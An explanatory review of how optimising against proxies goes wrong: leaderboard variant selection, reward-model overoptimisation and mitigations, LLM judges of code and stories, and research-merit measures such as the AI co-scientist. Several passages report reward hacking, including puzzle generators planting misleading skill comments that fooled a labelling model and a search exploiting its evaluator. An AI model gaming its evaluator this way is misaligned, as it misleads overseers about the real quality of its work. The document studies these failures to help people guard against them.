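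To see how much luck could affect a score, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. If that is the usual 95% margin, the best of 27 identical models would score about 21 points too high on average. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059. Luck alone would produce a gap that large less often, so selecting the better variant probably yields a somewhat better model as well as an inflated score.

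The likely size of the benefit is unclear. Singh and colleagues say in one place that their simulation shows a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, and in another that it shows a gain of about 50 points from 20.

Private variants also collect more of the public's prompts. When the researchers went from one variant to three, their share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. They then trained models on different mixtures of data. Raising the proportion of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test that closely follows the Arena's rankings, but brought limited benefits on other tasks.

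Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site. In November 2024, the researchers asked the operators why some models appeared in more contests than others. The operators published a policy the following month committing to show models at a consistent rate, but the researchers say the differences continued. They also recommend that the site publish every variant's score and limit each company to perhaps three private variants at a time. Publishing every score would at least let readers allow for luck when a score is the best of 27.

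### Stopping early and staying close

The simplest remedy for overoptimisation is to stop when true quality peaks, as Neth suggested for proxies in general. To locate the peak, developers need people to judge answers from several stages of selection, and those judgments have to reflect what the developers want. Early stopping also assumes that true quality will not recover later. With best-of-n, a rough estimate of the peak may be enough because true quality changes so little near it.

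A KL penalty is meant to keep the model close to the starting model, without anyone having to find where the gold score peaks. This approach relies on the reward model being reliable near the starting model, and it gives up any better answers that are far away. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting model. It only made training settle sooner, so in their experiment it worked like early stopping. They caution that other training settings might give a different result.

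The penalty can also fail when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, as Kwa and colleagues proved.

A weak penalty also reduces variety. The best model under the penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to

original probability × e^(r/λ)

Suppose that 60% of people prefer a formal answer and 40% a casual one, and that the original model gives each half the time. The Bradley-Terry scores then differ by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With λ = 1, the new model gives the formal answer 60% of the time. With λ = 0.1, it does so 98% of the time, and the casual answer nearly disappears although 40% of people prefer it. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues that common settings, including a weak penalty, build this loss of variety into the training goal. A stronger penalty preserves more variety but limits how much the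 model can improve.

### Several reward models

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models and uses, for example, the lowest score. An answer then has to exploit a flaw in every model to get a high score it doesn't deserve. If each of three models has flaws that 1 answer in 1,000 exploits, and the flaws are independent, only 1 answer in a billion exploits all three models. But if half of each model's flaws come from training data that all three share, about 1 answer in 2,000 still does.

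Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which ensembles reduced overoptimisation, including one by Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) with the phrase "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking" in its title. Ensembles take more compute to run, and taking the lowest score also rejects good answers that one of the models happens to underrate. They don't protect against flattery if the human choices favour it, since every model in the ensemble learns from those choices.

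### Picking from the top fraction

A quantilizer picks at random from the top-scoring fraction q of the original model's answers, so no answer can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under that model. If the original answers do harm c on average, the selected ones do at most c/q on average. With q at 1%, a kind of exploit that made up 1 in a million of the original answers makes up at most 1 in 10,000 of the selected ones.

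This guarantee depends on exploits being rare in the original model. If 5% of its answers are flattering, the limit is 100 times 5%, which is more than 100% and so rules nothing out. A quantilizer also gives up the best answers along with the exploits.

Taking the best of 100 answers has nearly the same effect as using a quantilizer to pick from the top 1%. Both methods make any given answer at most 100 times as likely as before. If scores are normally distributed, the selected answer's average score is 2.5 standard deviations above the mean with best-of-100 and 2.7 with the quantilizer. The quantilizer's limit doesn't depend on the number of candidates, as best-of-n's does, but it weakens over repeated rounds. If each of three rounds picks from the top 1% of the previous round's output, an answer can become up to a million times as likely.

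Softer selection rules give every answer some chance of being chosen but favour those with higher scores. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested one such rule on AI models that control robots, with 75 candidates at a time. No single setting of the rule was best on both of the paper's measures for every type of scoring error, and the paper calls the benefit "a modest mitigation".

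*Privacy Without Regret* analyses another randomised rule, assuming normally distributed errors. As the number of answers grows, the average error of the selected answer approaches a fixed limit, whereas under best-of-n it grows without bound. But the rule's win rate, judged by the proxy's score, stays below 100%. When the rule's noise setting equals the standard deviation of the errors, that win rate can't exceed about 76%, however many answers the model writes.

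## Language models as judges of writing and software

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to score or compare candidates. It needs only instructions, whereas a reward model must first learn from thousands of human comparisons. Someone who wants stories with surprising endings can ask the judge whether each ending is surprising, and start a search the same day. If the judge's answers are good enough, a search can select for any quality that people can describe in words.

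### Where judges match experts

Some of the best evidence for LLM judges comes from software. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) presents DevAI, a benchmark of 55 requests for small AI programs, with 365 requirements. Three experts checked the work of three coding systems against every requirement. At first, any two of them disagreed on roughly 10% to 30% of requirements, and they discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus. The whole exercise took 86.5 hours.

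An AI judge that could find and read a project's files agreed with the experts' consensus on 84% to 90% of requirements, depending on the coding system. The experts' own first verdicts matched the consensus on 85% to 89%, on average. This comparison slightly favors the experts, because the consensus came from their own verdicts. The judge took two hours and cost about $31, while the experts' time would have cost about $1,300 even at $15 an hour.

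The judge's accuracy depended largely on its access to the files. A simpler judge, which could not choose what to read, agreed with the consensus on only 60% of the requirements for OpenHands, one of the coding systems. OpenHands had met 43% of them, so a judge that always answered "no" would have agreed on 57%. When Zhuge and colleagues built up their own judge in stages, agreement was 65% when it only asked the question. Adding tools to map the project, find the relevant files and read them raised agreement to 90%. Adding a memory of past verdicts lowered it, because one mistake led to others.

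A good language-model judge can also be about as reliable as one expert when checking written answers against specific requirements. *PRBench* (2025) had experts and language models mark answers to 101 professional tasks against a rubric, or list of marking criteria. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Two experts reached 0.59 with each other. OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-4.1 both reached about 0.60 with the experts, and Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 0.54.

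### MADE

A judge that can check single requirements this well might also be able to guide a whole search. *Evolution without an Oracle* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) makes this claim for a system called MADE. The "oracle" is the kind of exact automatic score that FunSearch and AlphaEvolve depend on.

MADE uses language models in three roles. The first model splits a request into yes-or-no requirements, replacing "Is this chart good?" with questions such as "Is it a scatter plot?" and "Does it have a title?" The second model writes candidates. The third model judges each candidate, scoring every requirement 1 or 0 and commenting on what is wrong. A candidate's fitness is the share of requirements it meets, so a chart that meets six of eight scores 0.75.

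The search starts with four candidates and runs for up to three rounds. In each round, the best candidates pass unchanged into the next population, and the top half become parents. The writing model revises the parents using the judge's comments, so the changes address known faults instead of being random. The search stops early if a candidate meets every requirement.

| Measure | Before evolution | After evolution |
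|---|---|---|
| DevAI: requirements met | 48.5% | 61.9% |
| DevAI: tasks fully solved | 3.64% | 1.82% |
| InfoBench, hard set: answers that meet every constraint | 72% | 95% |
| BigGen: average score for reasoning, planning and similar skills (1–5) | 4.28 | 4.90 |
| MatPlotBench: similarity to a reference chart (0–100) | 46.2 | 59.9 |

For DevAI, "before" means the best of the first four candidates. On the other benchmarks, it means a single attempt by a language model. A DevAI requirement counts as met only if its prerequisites are also met.

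After evolution, the number of DevAI requirements met rose from 177 to 226 of 365, while the number of tasks solved fell from two to one of 55 (3.64% to 1.82%). A difference of one task doesn't show that evolution did harm, but meeting 49 more requirements produced no more finished programs, which are probably what a user would care about.

The fall is still odd because MADE copies its best candidate into the next round, so a solved task should stay solved. The judge may have given the same program a different verdict later. The requirements used in the search may also have differed from the benchmark's, or the two figures may come from separate runs.

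Zhao and colleagues' main comparison is between MADE and GPT-Pilot, an earlier coding system, which they list at 39.9%. Zhuge and colleagues' AI judge gave GPT-Pilot the same score, but their human experts gave it 29.0%. The judge counted three tasks as solved, and the experts counted one. That two-task error is larger than the change in MADE's own count of solved tasks. MADE's first four candidates also beat GPT-Pilot before any evolution took place, which accounts for 8.6 points of MADE's 22-point lead.

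The three rounds raised the cost per task from $0.07 to $0.28. For the same money, MADE could have written about 16 independent candidates and kept the best. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much the gain depends on revising earlier candidates. The judge's comments seem to help. When Zhao and colleagues passed on only the judge's scores, the result on MatPlotBench fell from 59.9 to 54.3, so the comments account for about 40% of the gain over a single attempt.

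But the judge also gave the final scores on MatPlotBench and BigGen, and selecting answers by a judge's ratings raises those ratings even when they are random. People, or a judge that the search had never used, would have to confirm these two gains. The InfoBench result is more convincing because its constraints are specific. The evolved answers were also slightly shorter than the originals (1,987 characters on average, down from 2,025), so they did not win by being longer.

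### Consistent judges can still be wrong

Zhao and colleagues tested the judge's reliability by having it score the same charts repeatedly. In one test they added noise to the images and rescaled them, and in the other they increased the randomness of the judge's output. The agreement between repeated ratings, measured by the intraclass correlation (where 1 is perfect), was 0.93 in the first test and 0.90 in the second.

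These tests show the judge is consistent, but a judge that always gave extra marks for bright colours would pass both, and a search guided by its scores would soon produce very bright charts. Zhao and colleagues also found that scores varied less for charts with high ratings, and suggest that the merits of good work are easier to agree on. Scores near the top of a limited scale also have less room to vary.

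Different LLM judges can make the same mistakes. *LitReview Arena* (2026) compared experts and two LLM judges on literature reviews written by AI systems. The two LLM judges agreed with each other more than 70% of the time on every aspect of quality, including those where they often disagreed with the experts. The experts agreed with each other 86% of the time on overall usefulness, so the task was not just a matter of taste. The paper suggests that the LLM judges both favor polished writing and give too little weight to whether the cited literature supports the claims.

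*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) found a similar pattern in marks for essays from the Thai bar exam. Three human examiners and 26 language models agreed on 12 of 15 marking decisions. On the other three, one examiner disagreed with the other two. 22 of the models agreed with the majority, and only one came close to the dissenting examiner. A panel of these models would have looked almost unanimous on the decisions where the examiners disagreed.

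### Puzzles with false labels

A candidate may contain statements about its own merits, and an LLM judge reads those too. Pourcel, Colas and colleagues (2023), in *Generating a Diversity of Challenging Programming Puzzles with Autotelic Generative Models*, ran into this problem with ACES, a system that evolves programming puzzles. ACES searches for hard puzzles that together cover many combinations of skills, and keeps them in a MAP-Elites-style archive with one cell for each combination.

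A language model attempts each puzzle 50 times, and the puzzle's difficulty score is the percentage of attempts that fail. A puzzle that the model solves 5 times scores 90. ACES discards any puzzle that the model never solves. Another language model labels each puzzle with the skills it requires, from a list of 20, and these labels determine the puzzle's cell.

In early experiments, the model that wrote the puzzles often produced simple, generic ones with comments listing the skills ACES had specified. The labelling model relied on these comments and filed the puzzles under rare combinations of skills. ACES then picked these puzzles unusually often as examples for the next generation, so the misleading comments spread. Dharna and colleagues add that this happened in a run that started from only three puzzles. Most of the archive's cells filled up, and it looked far more varied than it was.

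Pourcel and colleagues fixed this by hiding the comments. A separate model now describes each finished puzzle without being given the skills that ACES had requested, and the labelling model works from that description. They also checked the puzzles' variety with measures that the search had not used.

The difficulty score was harder to exploit because it came from real attempts to solve the puzzle. Pourcel and colleagues point out that it could still be exploited, since a puzzle that accepted any answer with a probability of 1 in 50 would look extremely hard. They never saw this happen, but they warn that every form of AI feedback can be exploited. Dharna and colleagues describe another evolutionary search, for prompts that draw unsafe responses from a language model. It exploited its own evaluator by getting safe responses classed as unsafe, and did better with a judge that compared responses.

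### Evolving stories

In *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, Bradley and colleagues (2023) used an LLM judge to evolve short texts, including stories about a spy and a politician. Their system is also based on MAP-Elites. One model generates a new story, given a few existing ones as examples. The system then prompts a judge to answer whether the story is good and on topic, and uses the probability of "yes" as the quality score. The judge's answers to further questions, such as whether the story is romance or horror, determine the story's cell in the grid.

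The search produced a better and more varied collection than any of the simpler methods, according to the judge's scores. To check this, co-authors and colleagues rated the quality of a sample of texts from 1 to 5, without knowing which method had produced them. The middle column below combines their quality ratings with the variety they saw.

| Method | Quality and variety, by human ratings | Average quality, by human ratings |
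|---|---|---|
| Quality-diversity search | 0.772 | 3.90 |
| One fixed prompt, used repeatedly | 0.767 | 4.13 |
| Search for quality alone | 0.650 | 3.53 |

The human raters saw almost no difference between the full search and a fixed prompt without search. They read only five texts from each selected run, so small differences mean little. But the full search's clear advantage in the judge's scores did not appear in the human ratings.

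Human and AI ratings rose together over most of the scale, but among texts with an AI score between 0.995 and 1, the AI score no longer predicted human ratings. An evolutionary search pushes the texts it keeps towards this range. Bradley and colleagues suspect that some texts contained features or phrases that raised the AI score without making the writing better.

Human raters gave an average of 3.9 to results from searches that began with three examples written by people, and 2.2 to results from searches that began with the model's own texts. The AI judge gave both groups about the same scores.

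The LLM judge was still better than a simpler automatic score, which measured how close a text's meaning was to a short description of the goal. The texts that won under that score closely resembled the description, "An opinion piece about eating vegetables and plant-based foods". In a matched comparison, people gave these texts an average rating of 1.7, compared with 3.2 for texts chosen with the judge.

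### Judges against readers

The survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) reports that LLM and human ratings agree well on how story-writing systems rank, but that their correlation on individual stories is moderate to weak. Ranking systems involves averaging over many stories, which cancels some of the errors, but an evolutionary search has to choose between individual stories.

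Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, collected 100 stories by people and 100 by five language models. Human readers and an LLM judge rated them from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities, without knowing who had written them. For creativity, the readers gave the human stories an average of 3.16 and the AI stories 3.27, but the difference was not significant. The judge gave the human stories an average of 4.90 and every AI story a 5.

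The judge also gave every AI story a perfect score for originality, value and three other qualities. These scores would be useless to a search, because all the candidates would tie. The judge's scores for the human stories varied a little, and their rank correlation with readers' scores was 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. The narrow range makes a high correlation harder to achieve, but it would also give a search little basis for choosing between candidates.

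Asking a language model to choose between two texts avoids identical scores, but the model often chooses poorly. In *Beyond Correctness* (2025), 14 language models agreed with people's preferences 53.9% of the time on average, when guessing would give 50%. Reward models trained on human preferences agreed 58.2% of the time. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) also found that leading language models did little better than chance at judging writing quality, and that reward models trained on professional editors' changes did best.

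Readers also disagree, so it matters whose judgment a scorer is meant to match. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, asked 28 writers from postgraduate creative-writing programmes and three language models to imitate 50 acclaimed authors. When the models worked from a prompt with examples, expert judges preferred the human version in 82.7% of comparisons. After the models were trained on an author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI version in 62%. Ordinary readers preferred the AI versions in both cases.

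*The Reader is the Metric* (2025) lists earlier studies that conflict in the same way, and tries to explain the differences by estimating how much weight each reader gives to various features of a text. A judge that accurately imitates the average reader may therefore be wrong for a literary magazine. Even experts applying the same creativity tests agree only moderately, with a kappa of 0.41 in one study the survey cites, so no judge could agree closely with all of them.

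### Position, length and familiar style

Some errors of LLM judges are systematic, and one cause is the order in which the texts are presented. *JudgeProfile* (2026) had language models compare pairs of texts on 87 attributes. For the median attribute, a judge's verdicts were consistent across the two orders only 77.8% of the time. The usual remedy is to run each comparison in both orders and count a win only if the verdicts agree. This doubles the number of comparisons and leaves some pairs undecided.

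Language models are also known to prefer long texts when judging, and *SAGE* (2026), a paper on judging literature, lists this among the standard biases. The size of the bias is hard to measure because longer texts may also contain useful detail. In Tutone and colleagues' study, the judge agreed with readers most closely on elaboration, with a correlation of 0.31, and they note that this quality is related to length and detail. The judge's creativity scores were most closely related to its own elaboration scores, while readers' creativity scores were more closely related to novelty, originality and surprise. A search guided by this judge would probably produce more elaborate stories, which the judge would rate as more creative.

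Recent language models still show a large preference for writing by language models. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 to write sections of real academic papers, then used both to judge whether the model's version or the human expert's was better. They chose the model's version in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on which model wrote the section and which judged it.

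Language models may favour AI writing when they act as judges because it resembles their own. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) tested part of this idea by comparing models at different stages of training. The later stages, which turn a raw language model into an assistant, made the model's own stories more predictable, meaning that each next word was easier to guess, but barely increased its preference for predictable stories as a judge. The preference for AI writing may therefore have other causes, such as a general preference for polish.

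### What a list of requirements leaves out

Splitting a quality into requirements should help with some of these errors. It allows partial credit, and the judge can point to the item that failed. If the errors on different items are independent, they also tend to cancel out. For example, a judge that gets each item wrong 10% of the time will usually make at most two mistakes on a list of ten, whereas a single verdict on the whole text is either right or wrong.

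Judging attributes separately may improve consistency less than it appears to. In *JudgeProfile*, when two judges each read a pair once, they agreed on 76.5% of separate attributes and 76.7% of overall preferences. Agreement on attributes rose to about 90% only after the researchers dropped the unstable verdicts.

Splitting a judgment into criteria works best when each criterion describes something visible in the text. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), judges came closest to human raters on such criteria. When the meaning of a mark depended on outside knowledge, such as how a typical learner writes, all the language models erred in the same direction. The results did not establish whether the models had read the criteria too literally, learned the same habits in training or tended to avoid top marks.

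Suppose someone asks for a 500-word essay on whether a town should close its high street to cars, and a model turns this into six requirements:

1. It states a position in the first paragraph.
2. It gives three reasons.
3. It cites evidence.
4. It responds to an objection.
5. It has a conclusion.
6. It is about 500 words long.

The first essay opens by supporting the ban because it would clean the air, help the shops and make the street safer. It cites a survey in which 62% of residents wanted "a greener town". It mentions that some people worry about deliveries, but its only answer is that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. Then it repeats its three reasons and ends at 500 words. It meets all six requirements, but it could be about any town, the survey didn't ask about cars, and the answer about deliveries doesn't address the worry.

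The second essay begins with the bakery, whose flour arrives by van at five in the morning. It uses a count of shoppers to show that most come by bus, discusses the effect on deliveries, and concludes that a ban from ten to four would cost the shops very little. It doesn't support a ban until the last paragraph, and then only for those hours. It develops one reason thoroughly and states its position late, so it meets four of the six requirements.

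MADE's formula would give the first essay 1.0 and the second 0.67, so the search would stop at the first, even though the judge answered every item correctly. The list checks whether an essay has evidence and an objection, but not whether the evidence supports the argument. One could add "Does the evidence support the reason?" and "Is the reply convincing?", and the first essay would fail both. But to answer them, the judge has to weigh the argument, which is the kind of open judgment the list was meant to replace.

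A list of requirements can leave out part of what people want from software too, even when experts write it. One DevAI task is to create images with the word "FUTURE" hidden in them and to check manually that the word is there. Its three requirements cover the script, the size of the images and the creation of images with the hidden word, but not the manual check. But software tends to fail visibly when a part is missing, so a list of requirements captures more of what people want from a program than of what they want from an essay.

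Human readers who use a list can have the same problem. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), three readers used a rubric to score essays written in Korean. All three gave each of four language models a higher average total than the students, by 9 to 31 points. The result was less one-sided for creative expression. The students received one more positive rating than Qwen2, one of the four models, although most of the readers rated two of Qwen2's essays positively and only one of the students'. The models' essays may well have been better overall, but a total across many items can hide those with almost no gap.

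A rubric can make an LLM judge worse. In the test with academic papers, the judges scored the model's version higher 100% of the time when they used a standard rubric, but preferred it at most 84.6% of the time when they chose between two versions. This supports Google's advice to AlphaEvolve's customers to keep such a judge out of the live score.

*Aligning Autoresearch* proposes revising the rubrics themselves. Its method adjusts them until a set of sections written by human experts scores higher than the model's versions. The human versions also scored higher under the revised rubrics on papers that were not used in the adjustment. This is encouraging, but the method assumes that the human version is better, and Chakrabarty and Dhillon's experts sometimes preferred the AI version. The revised rubrics might also reward signs of human authorship instead of quality. If so, a search that used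 them would produce text that imitates those signs, and only expert readers who did not know the source of each text could tell whether the writing had improved.

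## Scientific merit: publication counts, review scores and tournament ratings

The value of a scientific result may not be clear for years, whereas a reader can judge an essay after one reading. That value also depends on whether others repeat the result, build on it or ignore it. In *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, Smaldino and McElreath (2016) add that people have different criteria for excellence and that there are many ways to be a good scientist.

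Experts often disagree even about a finished paper. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) had four or five experts review each of 43 short research papers, with scores from 1 to 10. Single novelty scores had a standard deviation of about 1.7, and the published significance tests imply about 1.0 for the papers' average scores. The averages would have had a standard deviation of about 1.7 if reviewers had agreed perfectly, and about 0.8 if their scores had been unrelated. This implies a correlation of only about 0.2 between two reviewers' novelty scores for the same paper. The same calculation gives about 0.55 for effectiveness, meaning how well the proposed method worked. These are rough estimates from a small sample, but they suggest that reviewers agree more about what an experiment measured than about how original it was.

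### Counting papers

Universities and funders have to choose between scientists before the value of their work is clear, so they often count publications and citations. Smaldino and McElreath cite a study of evolutionary biologists hired by the CNRS, the French national research organisation. New recruits averaged 12.5 publications in 2005 and 22 in 2013.

Another common measure is the h-index, the largest number h such that a scientist has h papers with at least h citations each. To show how easy it is to inflate, researchers wrote six fake papers under an invented name, cited their own work heavily in them, and posted them on a university server. Google Scholar indexed the papers, and the researchers' h-indices rose sharply.

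Campbell's law, which the social scientist Donald Campbell described in 1976, holds that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Goodhart's law is about the measure losing its meaning, while Campbell's law also covers harm to the activity being measured. A university that hires by publication count may therefore end up with worse research as well as a less informative count.

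### How careful laboratories disappear

Campbell's law suggests people who respond to pressure, but Smaldino and McElreath argue that research can deteriorate even if every scientist is honest and ignores the incentives. In their simulation, 100 laboratories test hypotheses, publish results and pass on their methods. Each laboratory has a power W, which is the chance that it gets a positive result when a hypothesis is true, and an effort e from 1 to 100, which represents rigour. Its false positive rate, the chance of a positive result when a hypothesis is false, is

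α = W / (1 + (1 − W) × e)

More effort means fewer false positives, but careful work takes longer. The chance that a laboratory starts a new study in a given time step is

h = 1 − 0.2 × log₁₀(e)

The table shows a case in which one new hypothesis in ten is true, and laboratories can publish every positive result about a new hypothesis but no negative ones. Statistical power is 0.8, and there is no replication.

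| Effort | False positive rate | New studies per step | Papers per step | Share of papers that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 5% | 0.63 | 0.08 | 36% |
| 15 | 20% | 0.76 | 0.20 | 69% |
| 1 | 67% | 1.00 | 0.68 | 88% |

A laboratory that makes the least effort publishes almost nine times as many papers as one with an effort of 75. Making less effort saves some time, but most of the difference comes from false positives, which count as much as true discoveries.

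After each step, one of the older laboratories closes. The program then picks ten laboratories at random and copies the one that has earned the most from its publications, with occasional small changes to its traits. The copying represents students who set up their own laboratories and scientists who imitate successful colleagues. Smaldino and McElreath started every laboratory with an effort of 75 and ran the simulation for a million steps. Effort collapsed and false discoveries became much more common, although no laboratory cheated or changed its own methods to publish more.

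They then let laboratories replicate published findings. Every replication was publishable, and a laboratory whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times what the original paper had earned. Effort still fell to its minimum, though more slowly when a quarter or half of all studies had to be replications.

A simpler version of the simulation helps explain why. With enough replication, careful laboratories earned more on average than careless ones, but the few careless laboratories that happened to avoid a failed replication earned the most of all. Copying the best of ten favours these lucky laboratories, so a penalty that makes careless laboratories earn less on average may not be enough.

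Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, independently tested the simulation. The programmer rewrote it from the published description without first looking at the original code. The main result held, but the comparison revealed a coding error that had stopped laboratories from benefiting from their own tendency to replicate. In the corrected version, almost all studies became replications for a while, because quick, careless replications were easy to publish. Effort then fell so far that careless new findings were rewarded more than replications, and replication declined again.

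### Does real science work like this?

The evidence from real research is weaker than the simulation result. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering papers from 1960 to 2011. On average, studies had only a 24% chance of detecting a small effect, and this did not improve over the period, although statisticians repeatedly called for larger studies. That fits the idea that publication rewards small studies. But the simulation predicts a decline in power, while power in the reviewed studies was low throughout, which habit or lack of money could also explain.

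Smaldino and McElreath acknowledge that publication volume is rarely the only factor in a career, and that the quality of someone's work and the respect of colleagues can counteract it. How strongly the simulation favours the most productive laboratories seems to matter less. *Open science and modified funding lotteries*, a 2019 follow-up, also tested a version in which each laboratory's chance of being copied was proportional to its publications, and the results were only slightly less dramatic.

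Stewart and Plotkin (2020), in *The natural selection of good science*, object that the original simulation leaves out one of the main benefits of effort. A laboratory that reads widely and develops theory can choose better hypotheses to test. In their version, the chance that a chosen hypothesis is true is

P(true) = (b₀ + b₁ × (e − 1)) / e

where b₀ is the chance with the least effort and b₁ is the limit as effort grows. With b₀ at 1% and b₁ at 25%, an effort of 5 raises the chance to about 20%. True hypotheses produce more positive results, so effort can now increase the number of papers. In their simulations with these values, effort rose and false positives stayed close to the technical minimum, even without replication. When every laboratory had a 25% chance of picking a true hypothesis without any effort, careful work disappeared again.

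This objection is serious, but it does not remove the danger, because Stewart and Plotkin found that the careless outcome is also stable. A field can settle into either one, depending on where it starts. Their formulas also imply that a laboratory with the most effective techniques and the least effort would publish a positive result from every study, while careful laboratories would do so from fewer than 30% of theirs. Careful work survives in their version because laboratories change only slightly at a time, and a slightly less careful laboratory publishes less. A careful laboratory that abandoned all effort at once would publish over three times as much, unless colleagues noticed that it never had a negative result.

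### Google's AI co-scientist

Hiring committees choose between scientists, but AI systems now generate and select research ideas directly. Google's AI co-scientist is a group of language-model agents that develop hypotheses for a goal set by a scientist, such as finding an existing drug that might treat a certain cancer. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, describe a loop with four main steps:

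1. A generation agent reads the literature and proposes hypotheses, partly by simulating debates between scientists.
2. A reflection agent criticises them and searches the web for evidence.
3. A ranking agent compares hypotheses in a tournament, using a simulated debate to help decide each match.
4. An evolution agent refines them, and feedback from the tournament guides the next round.

The tournament gives each hypothesis an Elo rating, a system that comes from chess. The expected chance that A beats B is

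E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are their ratings. After a match, A's new rating is R_A + K × (S − E), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets how fast ratings change. If K is 32, a hypothesis rated 1,200 that beats one rated 1,400 had an expected chance of 24%, so it gains about 24 points. The expected chance is the Bradley-Terry formula in different units.

A language model picks the winner of each match here, whereas in chess the rules determine who has won. A high rating therefore means that the model usually picked a hypothesis over its rivals. If it tends to pick bold claims with a detailed mechanism, such hypotheses will rise in the ratings whether or not they are true.

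Gottweis and colleagues tracked the ratings across 203 research goals. Both the best rating and the average of the top ten rose as the system spent more time on a goal, with no sign of levelling off. On 15 difficult goals set by biomedical experts, the system's hypotheses were eventually rated above those of other language models and the experts' best guesses. But the same tournament produced these ratings, and Gottweis and colleagues say they are not based on independent ground truth.

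A small test with human experts provides some independent evidence. For 11 of the 15 goals, the experts who had set them ranked the outputs of four AI systems from 1 (best) to 4. The co-scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but random ranking would average 2.5 and would produce 2.36 or better about 40% of the time. The experts also gave the co-scientist the highest marks for novelty and impact, 3.64 and 3.09 out of 5. Gottweis and colleagues say that reliable conclusions will require larger studies.

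### What happened in the laboratory

Experiments are a better check, because their results don't depend on how persuasively a hypothesis is argued. The co-scientist suggested existing drugs for acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and oncologists chose five from its 30 top-ranked candidates. Three of the five inhibited cancer cells, and the other two had little or no effect.

The researchers then asked for drugs with no earlier evidence of working against this cancer. Experts picked three, and only one, KIRA6, had a clear effect. The table shows the concentration of KIRA6 that produced half of its maximum effect, so a lower number means the cells were more sensitive.

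| Cells | Concentration (nanomolar) |
|---|---|
| KG-1a (leukaemia) | 10 |
| NOMO-1 (leukaemia) | 144 |
| HL-60 (leukaemia) | 870 |
| MOLM-13 (leukaemia) | 1,750 |
| TK6 (not leukaemia) | 180 |

Gottweis and colleagues emphasise the 18-fold difference between KG-1a and the control cells. That is promising for one type of leukaemia cell, but two of the other three were less sensitive to the drug than the control cells.

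In a project on liver scarring, the system suggested three targets, and drugs aimed at two of them worked in miniature livers grown from human cells. Across the single drugs and the liver targets, 6 of 11 suggestions had a useful effect in the laboratory. The co-scientist's top-ranked hypothesis about how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria also matched a discovery that the researchers who set the question had not yet published.

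These successes show that the system can produce useful hypotheses, but they give little evidence that higher-rated hypotheses are better. The researchers tested only highly ranked suggestions, usually after experts had chosen among them. If half of the low-rated suggestions would also have worked, the tournament added almost nothing. A laboratory could check this by testing a random sample of hypotheses from across the range of ratings without knowing the ratings. Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, also warns that laboratory results of this kind support a hypothesis only under the conditions of the test, and do not establish a treatment for patients.

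### Research ideas before and after the experiment

Si and colleagues directly tested whether ideas that look good on paper lead to good research. In their first study, 49 researchers wrote ideas for new ways of prompting language models, and 79 experts reviewed these alongside ideas from an AI system, without knowing which were which. The AI system, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used a generate-and-select search. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), it generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. The experts rated the AI ideas significantly more novel than the human ideas.

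For the second study, Si and colleagues recruited 43 researchers to carry out 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the AI ideas. They assigned the ideas at random within each researcher's preferred topics. The researchers could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. They spent an average of 103 hours on each project. Then 58 experts reviewed their papers and code, again without knowing where the ideas came from. The table gives the average scores for the same ideas at both stages, on a scale of 1 to 10.

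| Measure | Human ideas, on paper | Human ideas, carried out | AI ideas, on paper | AI ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Reviewers scored the AI ideas 0.8 points higher overall than the human ideas before the experiments, and almost 0.6 points lower afterward. The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more on all four measures, so their initial lead was misleading. It is less certain that the human ideas were better in the end. The final differences are significant for most measures if every review counts separately, but not if each idea counts once. The second method is more appropriate because several reviews of one paper are not independent evidence about AI ideas in general.

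Reviewers of the written ideas often assumed that the method would work. One said that an AI idea would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, but that it was hard to predict whether they would. Once there were results, reviewers could see when a method barely improved on a simple prompt, and they noticed missing comparisons and how much computing the methods needed. Changes to the plans explain little of the gap. In six AI projects, the researchers replaced a proposed study using human judges with an automatic evaluation, but leaving out these six did not change the conclusions.

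Selection may have contributed. If the AI system's ranking model and the human reviewers both gave higher scores for the same superficial features, picking the top ideas from thousands would have favoured those features and raised the reviewers' scores. Si and colleagues did not test this. Doing so would have required carrying out some AI ideas that had not won the tournament.

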